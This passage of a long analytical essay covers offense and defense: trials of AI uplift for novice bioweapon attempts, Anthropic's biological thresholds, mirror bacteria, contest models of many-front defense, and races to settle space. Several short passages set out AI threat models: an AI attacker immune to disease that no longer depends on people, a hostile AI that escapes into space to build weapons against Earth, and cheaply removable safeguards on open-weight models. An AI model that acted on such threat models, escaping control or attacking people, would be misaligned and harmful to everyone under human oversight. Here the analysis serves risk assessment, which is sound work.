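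The trial had little power to detect a difference because so few people succeeded. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted success rates of 27 percent with AI and 12 percent without it. At the low success rate Hong and colleagues observed, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It also provides little evidence about a complete attack, since participants worked in an equipped laboratory and didn't have to obtain materials or carry out a whole project.

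*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the participants' chats and notebooks. In one task, 60 people with AI help got as far as requesting materials, but 31 of them had a plan that could not have worked. Of the other 29, 12 succeeded. Bad advice therefore explains part of the low success rate, and the paper also found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that mattered. The largest gap in the evidence is that nobody seems to have published a comparable trial with these newer models.

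Researchers disagree about how much would-be attackers' inexperience protects the public. Olvera argues in *Tacit Knowledge* that laboratory skill comes from years of mentorship and failure, which written instructions can't replace. Jia, Bostock and colleagues (2026) reply in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that relying on inexperience is a weak security strategy because some kinds of misuse require only basic skills. Test scores give some support to each side. On a set of difficult virology questions, leading experts averaged 22 percent and recent models scored between 55 and 61 percent, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. Beginners using AI scored only 28 percent, far below the models working alone.

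### Where AI companies draw the line

AI companies publish thresholds for when a model needs stronger protection. Anthropic has two for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could help people make known weapons, and CB-2 if it could help them develop new ones. Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* lists Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September 2026, as having CB-1 capabilities. In July, Anthropic had judged that Claude Opus 5 reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

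In June, Anthropic said that its decision to place Claude Mythos 5 below the second threshold, CB-2, was much less clear than for earlier models. It thought that the model, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, CB-2 once covered models that could assist moderately resourced teams with expert support, but now a model must be able to replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls the change a clarification, but Mythos 5 might have met the older wording.

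In November, Anthropic also placed Mythos 5.2 below CB-2. Graders estimated that expert teams would have needed 15 working days to reproduce their reports without the model, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5, but no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The blogger thezvi agreed with the decision in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* but wanted to know what score would have changed it.

Safeguards on the models can fail too. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that Anthropic's filters against biological weapons were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors. Safeguards on open-weight models offer even less protection because they are easy and cheap to remove, according to researchers at the policy institute RAND. But RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026) emphasizes that getting information from a model is only one small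 step toward an attack. This is a reason to combine model safeguards with screening, detection and the ability to trace an attack to its source.

### Mirror life

Mirror life would be the hardest case for defenders. Many biological molecules could exist in left-handed and right-handed versions, like a pair of gloves. All known life uses left-handed amino acids in its proteins and right-handed sugars in its DNA. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite of each, so immune systems and the organisms that eat bacteria might fail to recognize or digest it.

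Nobody has made a mirror bacterium, and *The story of mirror life* (2025) gives estimates of 10 to 50 years before anyone could. Thirty-eight scientists, some of whom had worked toward mirror life themselves, recommended in *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala et al., 2024) that nobody create one. According to *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* (McCarty and Moorhouse), the scientists' 300-page technical report says that such organisms could spread around the world, fatally infect people and drive vulnerable plants and animals to extinction.

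Some of the defenses described earlier would probably still work. Respirators filter particles physically, so the handedness of a microbe's molecules shouldn't matter. But a mirror bacterium might live in soil and water and infect crops and wild animals, which respirators can't protect. NTI warns that people might be unable to detect or stop it once it escaped. Defenders would then have to prevent its creation, which is a form of suppression rather than cheap defense.

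Mirror bacteria should be easier to prevent than most dangerous technologies, because they have little practical use and would endanger whoever made them. According to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*, the scientists who issued the warning don't believe anyone is now trying to make them. The danger may grow as the work becomes cheaper, since a single group that wanted to kill everyone could ignore a ban that every government supported.

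### What an attacker gains

A biological attack can kill millions of people without giving the attacker any land or wealth. Esvelt thinks pathogens that can cause pandemics are strategically useless to states because they spread slowly and kill indiscriminately. Powerful states therefore share an interest in preventing anyone from acquiring them.

Esvelt expects some weak states to want biological weapons as a deterrent and some extremists to want them for blackmail. Such threats are hard to make credible, because anyone can fake data about a new virus. Esvelt also describes zealots who want mass death for its own sake. Attacking would not make these people more numerous or richer, so selection should not favor them. But selection is slow, and one successful attack could threaten everyone's survival.

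The exception is an attacker who is immune. Suppose a hundred villages have 100 tonnes of grain each. One spends 7 tonnes to start an epidemic, and each of the others loses 30 percent of its grain. If the attacker also loses 30 percent of what it has left, its share of all the grain falls from 1 percent to 0.93 percent. If it is immune, its share rises to 1.32 percent. Its share grows whenever it loses less than about 25 percent of its remaining grain to the epidemic.

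In the earlier example of a village that destroyed one rival's grain, the attack was unprofitable when there were more than twelve villages. An epidemic harms all rivals at once, so having many of them gives no such protection. An epidemic also leaves fields and buildings intact, so an immune attacker could take them afterward. Something like this happened in the Americas after 1492, mostly unintentionally. Smallpox, measles and other diseases killed a large share of the population, while many Europeans had become immune in childhood, and settlers then took much of the land.

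A modern state planning a biological attack might try to protect its own people first. Esvelt argues that this would do little for powerful states, because the disease would spread slowly and everyone would notice who stayed healthy, so the victims would have time to retaliate.

AI systems could be immune to every human disease because they have no bodies to infect, and an AI attacker that didn't depend on people would lose nothing directly when people died. There is no public evidence that an AI agent has started a biological weapons project on its own, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1*. AI systems still depend on people to run power plants, make chips and repair datacenters, so an epidemic that stopped this work would soon harm them too.

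That dependence would weaken if robots took over the work. Beginners' lack of practical skills might also matter less if AI systems could run laboratories. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a test of how much of a simulated laboratory workflow GPT-6.2 Astra can carry out without help. Respirators, clean air and early warning would reduce the harm from an AI system's attack as much as from a terrorist's, unless the attacker also controlled the factories and networks that supply them.

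## Whether one offense-dominant domain is enough

An attacker who took over the computers that run respirator factories would weaken a country's defense against disease without handling a pathogen. Connections like this one make it harder to satisfy premise 4, that no remaining domain or threat makes aggression advantageous again. How much harder depends on whether a failure in one domain causes failures in the others.

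### How separate efforts combine

In 1983 the economist Hirshleifer described three ways in which many people's efforts can produce something they all share. In a weakest-link structure, everyone gets only as much as the smallest effort provides. *The attack and defense of weakest-link networks* (Kovenock, Roberson and Sheremeta, 2018) cites his example of an island surrounded by dikes, where the sea comes in at the lowest section, however high the others are. In a summation structure, only the total matters, as when villages pool grain to feed a shared guard. In a best-shot structure, only the largest effort matters, as when several villages look for a cure for the same disease and can all use the best one.

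In a weakest-link structure, people have less reason to leave the work to others. An islander who neglects his own stretch of dike floods himself along with everyone else, whereas a village that doesn't look for a cure can wait for another village to find one. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) reported experiments that strongly confirmed this difference. This is mildly encouraging for shared defenses. But nobody gains from building higher than the lowest section, so if one islander can afford only a meter of dike, the others have to help pay for his section to get more protection.

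When every defender must succeed and attackers need only one success, defenders face a weakest-link problem and attackers face a best-shot problem. *The Attack-and-Defense Group Contests* (Chowdhury and Topolyan, 2016) analyzes a contest of this kind between a group of defenders and a group of attackers. In equilibrium only one attacker exerts any effort, and it isn't always the one with the most to gain. The attackers therefore don't need to cooperate, whereas the defense needs every defender to contribute.

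### Winning on every front

Clark and Konrad (2007), in *Asymmetric Conflict*, modeled a defender who must win every front against an attacker who needs to win only one. They found that when there are many fronts, the defender's payoff is zero even if it has an advantage on each of them. In equilibrium, the defender sometimes surrenders without making any effort.

Kovenock and colleagues model the case without a defensive advantage. On each front, a side's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort there. With n fronts, the defender gains from fighting only if it values holding all of them more than n − 1 times as much as the attacker values a single breach.

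In one of their cases, a defender has four fronts. Holding all four is worth 200 to the defender, and a breach is worth 40 to the attacker. The defender spends about 16 on each front and the attacker about 3. The defender wins each front five times out of six but holds all four only 48 percent of the time, and its average profit is 32. If a breach is instead worth 80 to the attacker, the defender's average profit falls to zero, and it leaves every front undefended about one time in six.

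A defender with a defensive multiplier of k gains from fighting on n fronts only if k times its stake exceeds n − 1 times the attacker's, so a larger k lets it defend more fronts. At k = 10, a village whose store is worth as much to raiders as to its owners gains nothing from fighting if it has eleven or more fronts.

Villages that can show raiders their guard do better, but they still need a separate guard on every front. At k = 10, a guard of 10 tonnes stopped all raids on a store of 100 tonnes. With five fronts, the village needs 50 tonnes of guards, as much as it would need for one front at k = 2.

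Kovenock and colleagues also had 96 students play the game with four fronts. In the version where each side's chance of winning a front depends on its share of the effort there, attackers should in theory spread their effort across all the fronts. They did so less than a quarter of the time, and more than half the time they attacked at most one. A game played by students for small sums is weak evidence about wars. The fronts in the experiment were also equally strong, whereas a real attacker who concentrates on one front will probably look for the weakest.

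### Fifty years with one weak domain

Suppose, for illustration, that a society has five domains to defend. Each year, four of them each have a 99.9% chance of holding, and the fifth has a 90% chance. A breach in any domain is final, and the risks are independent and constant from year to year.

| Change | Chance that all five domains hold for fifty years |
|---|---|
| None | 0.4% |
| The four strong domains become perfect | 0.5% |
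| The weak domain improves from 0.9 to 0.95 | 6% |
| The weak domain improves to 0.99 | 50% |
| The weak domain improves to 0.999 | 78% |

Perfecting defense in the four strong domains barely improves the odds of survival, while halving the yearly risk in the weak one makes survival about fifteen times as likely. Effort should therefore go to the weak domain unless improving it is vastly more expensive. A government that spends most of its budget on missile defense because engineers know how to improve it could be neglecting a weaker domain.

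The strong domains matter more once defense in the weak one has caught up with theirs. Four domains that each have a 0.999 chance of avoiding a breach in a given year have an 18 percent chance of at least one breach in fifty years, so even a very well-defended society can't ignore them for long.

### Keeping one breach from becoming total

The example is so bleak because any breach is final. Often a breach costs only part of what the defender has.

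Paarporn and Marden (2026), in *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma*, survey games in which two sides divide fixed budgets among several fronts, and whoever commits more to a front wins it. In the version they use for security problems, a defender that loses everything with any one front does as well as it would against an attacker with n times the budget on a single front. If each front instead holds its own share of the value, the number of fronts makes no difference. For a defender with ten times the attacker's budget, their formulas give:

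| Number of fronts | Chance of keeping everything, if one loss is fatal | Average share kept, if each front holds an equal share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 95% |
| 5 | 75% | 95% |
| 10 | 50% | 95% |
| 20 | 25% | 95% |

*Networked Multi-Resource Defense Capabilities in a General Lotto Game* (2026) uses the same quantity, the number of fronts times the attacker's budget divided by the defender's, to measure the attacker's strength. The budgets are fixed, so these models don't address whether an attack is worth making. They show how much a defender gains by dividing its property so that no single loss is fatal. For example, a village that splits its grain among twenty storehouses loses only the grain in the ones that are raided, rather than all of it when one falls.

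Spare routes can help even more. Paarporn and Marden describe a network with three routes from a source to a destination and four points along each. The defender needs only one complete route, so the attacker must break all three. If each point independently holds with probability 0.9, the chance that all twelve hold is 28 percent, but the chance that at least one route survives is 96 percent. A second well or a reserve power supply works the same way, as long as the same attack can't disable both the main supply and the backup.

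A society can also use its strength in one domain to respond to a breach in another. Soldiers can arrest hackers, and a town can ration its stored food while it deals with an epidemic. If the other domains contain all but one in fifty breaches of the weak one, the chance of getting through fifty years without a final loss rises from 0.4 percent to 74 percent. The society would still suffer about five breaches in that time, and its response would have to work each time.

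All these remedies depend on one failure not causing others. Extra storehouses add little protection if the same software locks all of them, and isolating a hundred towns does little to protect them from a mirror bacterium that spreads through the soil. Splitting things up can also make each part harder to defend, because every storehouse has its own door to guard. Separation seems most useful against theft and sabotage, and least useful against anything that spreads on its own.

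### Whether cheap weapons require concentrated power

The LessWrong post *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?* is much more pessimistic. It predicts that advanced AI will make extremely destructive weapons cheap and that such AI will keep getting cheaper to train, so eventually a few people could destroy the world. A related post, *AI and Cheap Weapons*, argues that even human-level AI assistance could help non-state groups acquire biological, chemical and cyber weapons. An attacker could choose whichever weapon defenders had neglected, or release two pathogens at once, so defenders would have to be ready for all of them. A single cheap weapon that threatens everyone would defeat a program of spreading defensive technology, however well the program worked against other weapons.

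The post concludes that the only realistic protection is to stop such weapons from spreading, which would take an authority much stronger than everyone else. The author expects the United States and China to play this role by taking control of the most advanced AI. Ordinary people could still use AI for medicine and most other purposes, but only through systems the authority controlled.

The author thinks this might turn out acceptably. If AI makes production very cheap, a few rulers with even slight concern for others could give everyone a good life. More ruthless rulers couldn't easily push the generous ones aside, because both would have the same terrible weapons, just as the United States can't simply impose its will on nuclear-armed North Korea. If so, deterrence would protect generous values among the powerful, as cheap defense was supposed to protect them everywhere.

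One commenter objected that people also enjoy power over others, and that for many this urge is stronger than the urge to be kind. The commenter argued that a handful of rulers with nothing to fear would probably produce a lot of abuse and a little charity. The commenter also called North Korea a poor example for the post, because its weapons protect a government whose citizens have no similar threat to use against it.

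The commenter also distinguished harming the strongest powers from defeating them, arguing that a terrorist cell could hurt an army but not beat it because biological weapons are slow and drones can stop other drones. The commenter considered "cheap offense-dominant weapons" to be "a good thing" because rulers have treated ordinary people better when those people could threaten them, as when firearms let a peasant kill a knight.

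The author answered that China had gunpowder for about a thousand years and remained a monarchy. European history only partly supports the commenter, since siege guns strengthened kings against local lords. The author added that giving everyone access to superintelligent AI would be like giving every North Korean a nuclear weapon. The government would lose its power to oppress, but everyone would depend on the restraint of the worst person in the country.

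In another forum comment, Choussat adds that people who run large technology companies could already ruin many of their users by releasing private data, yet very rarely do. This is some evidence that powerful people restrain themselves. But courts, competitors and the press also constrain those companies, and a government with a monopoly on the strongest AI might face no outside constraints.

The commenter seems right about conquest and the post seems right about ruin, because a weapon that can't defeat an army can still kill most of the people the army is meant to protect.

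Even so, one offense-dominant domain isn't enough to establish the post's conclusion. The weapon would also have to be able to destroy nearly everything despite separation and reserves, and narrower controls would have to fail. Screening DNA orders, for example, requires governments to regulate a limited number of suppliers, which is far less drastic than a monopoly on advanced AI. Narrow controls would fail if people could make the weapon from ordinary materials, as in Bostrom's vulnerable world.

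The post also claims that defense spending must grow exponentially as threats and attackers multiply, but in the weakest-link game it grows in proportion to the number of fronts times the attacker's budget. Doubling both quadruples the spending a defender needs, which may still be more than a small community can afford.

Concentrated power would create a weak domain of its own. Suppose the authority prevented every attack but had a 1 percent chance each year of falling under a cruel ruler whom nobody could remove. The chance of avoiding such a ruler for fifty years would be about 61 percent, compared with 0.4 percent in the earlier example and 74 percent for a society that contains most breaches. All three figures come from invented risks. The choice depends on the real risks, which nobody can estimate with confidence.

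### Breaches that enrich and breaches that destroy

Attackers who can take property through the one offense-dominant domain grow richer with each success, so selection favors aggression again even if the other domains are well defended. Attackers need to specialize only in that domain, much as a garter snake that tolerates one poison can eat newts that kill other predators.

But a defense against theft can fail one time in ten and still be good enough. A village that takes up raiding gives up 20 tonnes of its own production. If one in ten of its raids succeeds against a store of 100 tonnes, it gains 10 tonnes on average and falls behind villages that farm. Owners can also limit how much an intruder can reach. If thieves can get only 15 tonnes through a village's computers, even a raid that always succeeds isn't worth the lost production.

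The same failure rate could be disastrous where a breach destroys everything. Selection usually doesn't favor destroyers and may make them rarer, but a single success can end the competition before they become rare enough. Suppose 5,000 people want to destroy civilization, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of succeeding in any year. If their number never changes, the chance that one succeeds within fifty years is 92 percent. If it halves every 25 years, the chance is still about 75 percent.

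As with the poisoned well, the owner of a purely destructive weapon can also profit if other people pay them not to use it. Governments can remove that reward by refusing to pay, but they would still need to find the few people who would use the weapon even without it.

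## Expansion without aggression

A society could defend itself well in every domain and still end up with a tiny share of the world's resources, because its neighbors grew faster or reached unclaimed land first. This would hurt peaceable societies if ruthless values make people better at settling land as well as at raiding.

The main reason to think they don't is the strategy-stealing assumption, discussed earlier because threats are a problem for it. In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), Paul Christiano describes it as the assumption that a group of people can match any strategy of a similarly sized AI with bad goals and gain a similar amount of influence over the long-run future. The name comes from a proof about games like tic-tac-toe, in which the first player could copy any winning strategy the second player might have.

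Suppose one group wants a world of flourishing people and another wants paperclips. Both need energy, materials and safety, and would use them differently only at the end. If the first group starts with 30 percent of the resources and copies whatever strategies work, it should still have about 30 percent when the competition is over.

Christiano assumed this for the sake of argument and doesn't claim that it always holds. He worries, for example, that some people will hand their resources to an AI system that seemed like a good idea at the time. The commenter Wei Dai doubted that people could copy a strategy too subtle for them to understand.

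### Values that want only to grow

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks the assumption may fail even for a group that makes no mistakes. His hardest case is a group with locust-like values, which wants only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. Suppose a group that reaches a new galaxy can burn most of it to travel 1 percent faster to the next one. A paperclip maximizer would hate to do this because it wants the galaxy for paperclips, but a locust-like group would lose nothing it cares about.

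In a hypothetical example, two groups own 100 stars each, and another 100 stars lie unclaimed between them. Either group can burn 40 of its own stars to travel faster. If both burn or neither does, they split the unclaimed stars evenly, but if only one burns, it gets them all. The first group wants to live around its stars, while the second, the locusts, values every star it reaches, burned or not.

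| What happens | Stars the first group has left | Stars the locusts have reached |
|---|---|---|
| Neither burns | 150 | 150 |
| Both burn | 110 | 150 |
| Only the locusts burn | 100 | 200 |
| Neither burns, and the locusts get 60 of the unclaimed stars | 140 | 160 |

If both groups wanted to live around their stars, each would prefer 150 to 110, so they would have a strong reason to agree not to burn any. But the locusts get 150 either way, so they have no reason to agree. Carlsmith worries that they like burning stars for its own sake, in which case an agreement to stop would deny them what they want.

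Locusts that care only about how far they spread might accept the deal in the last row. The deal would save 80 stars from burning, but it would give the locusts more than an even share, so other groups would have a reason to pretend to be locusts. Bargaining can therefore reduce the waste without removing the advantage of caring only about growth.

It's unclear how likely anyone is to value growth for its own sake. Nobody has to design such values, though, because a group that starts to hold them will tend to grow a little faster than one that doesn't.

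### Selection at the frontier

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) worked out how selection would shape settlers who spread from star to star for a very long time. He assumed that whoever lands first at a star gets it, since it's hard to see how anyone could enforce a claim to an empty star against ships traveling near the speed of light. He also assumed that settlers' values vary and that each colony can act on its own values.

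In his model, a colony grows for a while, then launches probes, most of which hit dust or break down on the way. Let x be the distance of each jump and T the time from one landing to the next, including the years a colony spends growing. The frontier moves at the highest speed x/T at which each colony still replaces itself.

A colony on the frontier therefore launches just enough probes for one to survive on average. If two survived, the colony could have launched earlier or aimed farther, and another colony that did so would pull ahead. So all of the growth at each star goes into reaching the next one.

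Small differences in speed matter a lot in such a race. Suppose stars are 10 light years apart, and settlers who put all their resources into the next jump take 11 years per star. Settlers who reserve some resources for schools and concerts take 1 percent longer. After 100 jumps they are 11 years, or one star, behind. After 1,000 jumps they are ten stars behind, and the faster settlers can spread sideways and surround them.

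Tougher probes are worth even more than this suggests. If one probe in a trillion would survive a trip, halving the danger per light year raises the odds to one in a million. Hanson compared the result to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. Colonies that fall behind would still have their ancestors' values, so they would hurry after the frontier without settling down.

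Hanson's fast settlers leave behind resources that take too long to exploit, which might include most starlight. This is a reason for some hope, because slower settlers with other values could arrive later and live on what remains. Hanson didn't model these later waves and called this perhaps his most serious omission.

Generous settlers could also copy the racers at first, spending everything on the next jump until the frontier had moved on, and only then building schools. The instruction to switch would add almost nothing to a probe's weight. If it slowed the probe by one part in a trillion, the probe would arrive less than four days late after travelling 10 billion light years. The race must also end, because the expansion of the universe puts most galaxies permanently out of reach.

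This plan needs settlers who keep the same goals through thousands of generations of racing. Digital minds could compare many copies of their goals and correct errors, which animals can't do with their genes. But Hanson's result depends on values varying, and a single colony that drops the instruction to stop would have a slight advantage from then on.

Sandberg (2018) notes in *Space races* that selection has much less time to work if probes fly directly to distant galaxies and each lineage makes only a few stops.

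### Leaving first or traveling faster

Under first possession, territory goes to whoever arrives first, who isn't always whoever left first. Suppose settlers leave the solar system at 90 percent of the speed of light. Rivals who stay behind for 1,000 years, develop better engines and leave at 91 percent would eventually overtake them.

The rivals catch up where the time they save on the trip equals their 1,000-year late start. At a distance of L light years, they save L/0.90 − L/0.91 years, which reaches 1,000 when L is about 82,000. By then the first group has been traveling for 91,000 years and the rivals for 90,000. The rivals get everything beyond that distance without attacking anyone or taking anything that anyone owned.

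A sphere of 82,000 light years contains nearly all of the Milky Way, so the first group still gets more than 100 billion stars. But the rivals get the other galaxies, and hundreds of millions of them are within reach at such speeds. Cheap defense doesn't help the first group, because nobody attacks it.

The example might make a pause to think before leaving look free. Whether it is free depends on what rivals do during the pause:

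- **No rivals.** Sandberg puts the farthest matter anyone could ever reach at roughly 15 billion light years away. That limit shrinks by about one light year for every year of delay. A thousand-year pause would lose about one part in five million of the reachable volume.
- **Rivals leave at once, but ships are still improving.** The group that waits for better ships can overtake them, as in the example. Over a billion light years, even a speed gain of one part in a billion is worth a one-year wait.
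- **Rivals leave at once, and everyone has the same top speed.** The group that waits never catches up. If both groups start from the solar system, it loses every star and galaxy that its rivals aim for.

The last case is harsh because both groups start from nearly the same place. If they start 1,000 light years apart and travel close to the speed of light, each is first to about half of all distant targets. A 500-year pause by one group cuts its share to a quarter, and a 1,000-year pause cuts it to nothing. Two groups in the solar system are only light-hours apart, so in principle a one-day pause would cost a group its entire share. In practice, random delays and breakdowns would probably erase a one-day lead.

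A group loses little by reflecting while its engineers are still making large improvements, but it loses much more by reflecting further once they reach the limits of physics. Sandberg expects that sensible competitors might all wait until then. The group with the most resources would win the resulting race, so weaker groups would be tempted to launch early and in secret.

### How much speed resources can buy

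In Hanson's wildfire scenario, colonists burn more resources the more speed those resources give them. Close to the speed of light, even a small gain in speed takes an enormous amount of energy. The table gives the energy needed to launch a probe as a multiple of its rest-mass energy, excluding the fuel needed to slow down at the destination.

| Speed | Launch energy | Years to travel a million light years |
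|---|---|---|
| 0.9c | 1.3 | 1,111,000 |
| 0.99c | 6.1 | 1,010,000 |
| 0.999c | 21 | 1,001,000 |
| 0.9999c | 70 | 1,000,100 |

Launching a probe at 0.9999c instead of 0.999c takes more than three times the energy and shortens a million-year trip by about 900 years. Beyond some speed, the probe also can't survive the trip, because thin interstellar gas acts like a beam of radiation at these speeds. Sandberg estimates that the gas would heat a one-meter cubic probe to the melting point of iron at what works out to about 0.997c. Slimmer probes could go faster, and dust sets a separate limit.

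Sandberg concludes that the resources needed to reach top speed are tiny compared with the space settlers could reach, so a race needn't waste much. If he's right, locusts would gain little from burning galaxies, because everyone would be near top speed anyway.

But equal speeds could also lead to a different kind of waste. If two groups' probes would arrive at about the same time, each group can improve its odds by sending more probes, which Sandberg compares to lottery tickets. The waste could be large. Under the contest formula from the village example, if two groups each own half a galaxy and compete for another whole galaxy, each does best to use up half of what it owns. They then split the new galaxy evenly, which they could have agreed to do at the start without using up half a galaxy between them.

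I would give Sandberg's conclusion more weight for speed than for the number of probes, since nothing in physics stops a group from launching more.

A group that rushes to claim distant targets can also lose them to one that expands nearby first. In one of Sandberg's examples, a group spends 80 percent of a solar system's resources to send probes at 0.83c to a target 200 light years away, which takes 240 years. A second group's probes can reach only 0.55c and would take 361 years. But if the second group first settles nearby stars and uses their resources to launch faster probes, it can arrive in 214 years. It has to spend at least 7 years gathering resources, and if it spends more than 40, it arrives too late.

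### Outgrowing the world without leaving it

The same could happen on Earth before anyone reaches another star. In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world after AGI?*, published by the research organization Forethought, Davidson (2025) asks whether the country that leads in AI could end up producing more than 99 percent of the world's output. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work people do. Davidson argues that a leading country might gain complete dominance this way without acting aggressively or breaking any international norms.

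When countries grow at the same steady rate, their relative sizes don't change. If output doubles every year and one country is a year behind another, it always has half as much. But AI systems that build more AI systems might speed up growth as the economy gets larger.

Suppose the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes 20 percent less time than the last. The leader doubles 13 times in about 4.7 years and becomes about 8,000 times as large. A country following the same path a year later is only 70 times as large as when it started. The leader has more than 99 percent of their combined output, even though the other country has grown faster than any in history. Real growth would probably hit limits in energy, land or raw materials, perhaps before the gap became this large.

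Forethought's newsletter adds that the leader could outgrow the world only if it tried hard to. Selling its technology or letting rivals copy it would help them keep up. Secrets may leak less once AI systems do most of the research, because there would be fewer people who could change employers or spy. Davidson's economic analysis sets aside the possibility that other countries would use force to stop the leader.

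In that case, the growing country has attacked nobody, and its frightened neighbors are the ones with a reason to strike first. Cheap defense would then protect the country that is pulling ahead.

### The race for sunlight

Nearly all the energy in the solar system comes from the Sun, and a thousandth of its output is about 20 billion times the power that people use today. A country or company could collect this energy with thin solar panels in orbit around the Sun, built by robots from asteroids. The panels could power the mining needed to make more panels.

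Most growth of this kind happens at the end. Sandberg and Stuart Armstrong sketched a plan to dismantle Mercury and build collectors from it, in which robots mine 99 percent of the material in the last 4 of 31 years. Until then, an observer might mistake the project for ordinary mining.

Suppose the area of a group's panels doubles every eight months. After four years it is 64 times as large, so a rival starting then would have to launch 64 times as much equipment to catch up. If the first group spent 500 million dollars to start, its rival would need 32 billion. A rival with the same machines would have a strong reason to start at once, so a four-year gap may be unlikely. The machines also have yet to be built.

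The first group could also stop its rival's growth without touching the rival's panels, by putting its own panels closer to the Sun. At half the distance, a quarter of the area blocks the same share of the light. The effect is small until these panels cover much of the sky as seen from the Sun, since covering 10 percent of it blocks only about 10 percent of the light.

A rival could place its solar panels closer to the Sun than the first group's, the first group could then move closer still, and so on until heat stopped them both. A flat black panel facing the Sun would be at about 60°C at Earth's distance and about 770°C at a tenth of that distance, which is hot enough to melt aluminum. The sunlight might then go to whoever had the most heat-resistant panels.

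Shading is hard to classify as either expansion or aggression. The first group has stolen the light if the rival owned what was falling on its panels, but has only claimed an unowned resource if nobody owns sunlight. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars countries from claiming territory in space, but it has no rule about blocking another party's sunlight. Strong defenses make the problem worse, because the rival would have to attack the first group's well-protected panels to get its sunlight back.

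### Whether defenders have to expand too

A peaceful group might want to stay out of all these races and just defend what it has. *Space colonization and scientific discovery could be mandatory for successful defensive AI*, an online forum post, argues that this might be fatal. Suppose people keep their defensive AIs on Earth because the police forces, armies and companies that run them have no mandate to settle space. A hostile AI that escapes into space could then use the resources there to build a laser with a beam wider than the Earth, or steer a large asteroid toward us.

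The post generalizes this into a rule that defenders must control enough resources to beat any weapon someone could build from the resources the defenders leave unused. If the rule holds, a group can't simply opt out of expansion, and values that forbid expansion are at a disadvantage even when everyone else's defenses are strong.

One commenter replied that a huge, thin laser in space would be easy to break, so a defender on Earth could destroy it with a projectile, using a fraction of the resources needed to build the laser. Someone answered that the hostile AI could build it farther away. I think the commenter's point still weakens the rule, since defenders who can see a weapon under construction only need enough reach to destroy it early, which takes far fewer resources than matching it. But they would still need a permanent presence in space and a good view of most of the solar system.

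### Agreeing on shares

Racing is wasteful largely because first possession rewards speed. On April 22, 1889, about 50,000 people raced into central Oklahoma to claim two million acres that the U.S. government had opened to settlers. Some, later known as Sooners, slipped in before the start and took good plots, and courts revoked some of their claims. The government could treat the land as unowned only because it had pressed the Creek and Seminole nations to give up the land.

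The fishers of Alanya avoided a race by drawing lots for their spots, so nobody gained by arriving early. Groups on Earth could do the same with galaxies, or divide them in proportion to each group's resources. A group with a guaranteed share could spend a thousand years deciding how to use it. Most groups should like such a deal, as the example with the 300 stars shows.

An agreement about how to expand would be hard to keep. Hanson (2008) writes that the frontier's character will depend on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. Sandberg thinks that coordination can't be enforced over large distances, so groups would have to set good rules before they lose contact. A treaty signed after the ships leave may take thousands of years to reach them.

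Cheap defense makes the agreement harder to enforce. Suppose a group breaks it by taking someone else's galaxy. If holding a galaxy takes far fewer resources than capturing one, the rightful owner will arrive to find a thief it lacks the resources to remove. The size of the defender's advantage depends on the physics of interstellar war, but the larger it is, the more a thief gains by arriving first.

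Enforcement would therefore have to happen mostly at launch, while every group is still within a few light hours of the others. Inspectors could check where probes are going and whether their instructions respect the agreed shares. A group with much to lose at home would hesitate to cheat, but a locust-like group that planned to leave for good would not, so the others would have to stop it from launching.

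## War between stars and between galaxies

In November 2025, Millidge tried to work out how large a defender's advantage would be in space by imagining a war between the Milky Way and Andromeda, which are 2.5 million light years apart. In his scenario, a different civilization fills each galaxy, collects the energy of its stars and has nothing useful left to invent, and neither can travel faster than light. He considers this close to the best case for an attacker, because most galaxies are much farther apart.

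The attacker can choose among lasers, projectiles that travel at nearly the speed of light, and ships that slow down and land. Millidge concludes that the war would be defense-dominant if the defender were prepared. He adds that he isn't a physicist and could easily be wrong about details, and some of his numbers need correcting.

### Lasers against fixed and moving targets

A civilization that surrounds its stars with solar collectors could turn their light into laser beams. The space between galaxies would absorb almost none of a beam, so the attacker uses up only the energy it sends. The defender gets no warning because nothing travels faster than the beam. Millidge imagines a beam of 10³⁵ watts, about 1 percent of the Milky Way's starlight, hitting an area a few hundred kilometers across.

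He and Wiblin both say that this beam would blow the Earth apart in microseconds. That takes about 10³² joules, so the beam would need at least a millisecond, but the Earth would still be destroyed. The size of the laser matters more. A beam spreads as it travels, and its spot has a radius of r = 1.22λL/D, where λ is the wavelength, L the distance and D the width of the laser array. At a wavelength of one micrometer, a spot with a radius of 300 kilometers needs an array 96 million kilometers wide, nearly two-thirds of the distance from the Earth to the Sun. Millidge wrote of arrays thousands of kilometers wide, but one 3,000 kilometers wide would make a spot 19 million kilometers across.

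Other writers have erred in the opposite direction. *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, an unsigned critique of Millidge, calculates an array at least a thousand times too wide. *The Physics of Intergalactic Force Projection* (2026) rejects lasers between galaxies partly because it overestimates the size of the spot from a planet-sized array by a factor of a thousand. An array of the right size would cover less than 3 percent of a sphere as wide as the Earth's orbit. At one kilogram per square meter, it would weigh a tenth as much as the Moon. A civilization that owned a galaxy could probably build that, though it would have to keep the whole array aligned to within a fraction of a micrometer.

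Correcting the array size helps a defender who moves around, but it hardly helps a planet. An attacker who didn't know where the Earth was on its orbit could widen the beam to cover the whole orbit, which takes an array only 190 kilometers wide. At 10³⁵ watts, the beam would still be a billion times as bright as sunlight.

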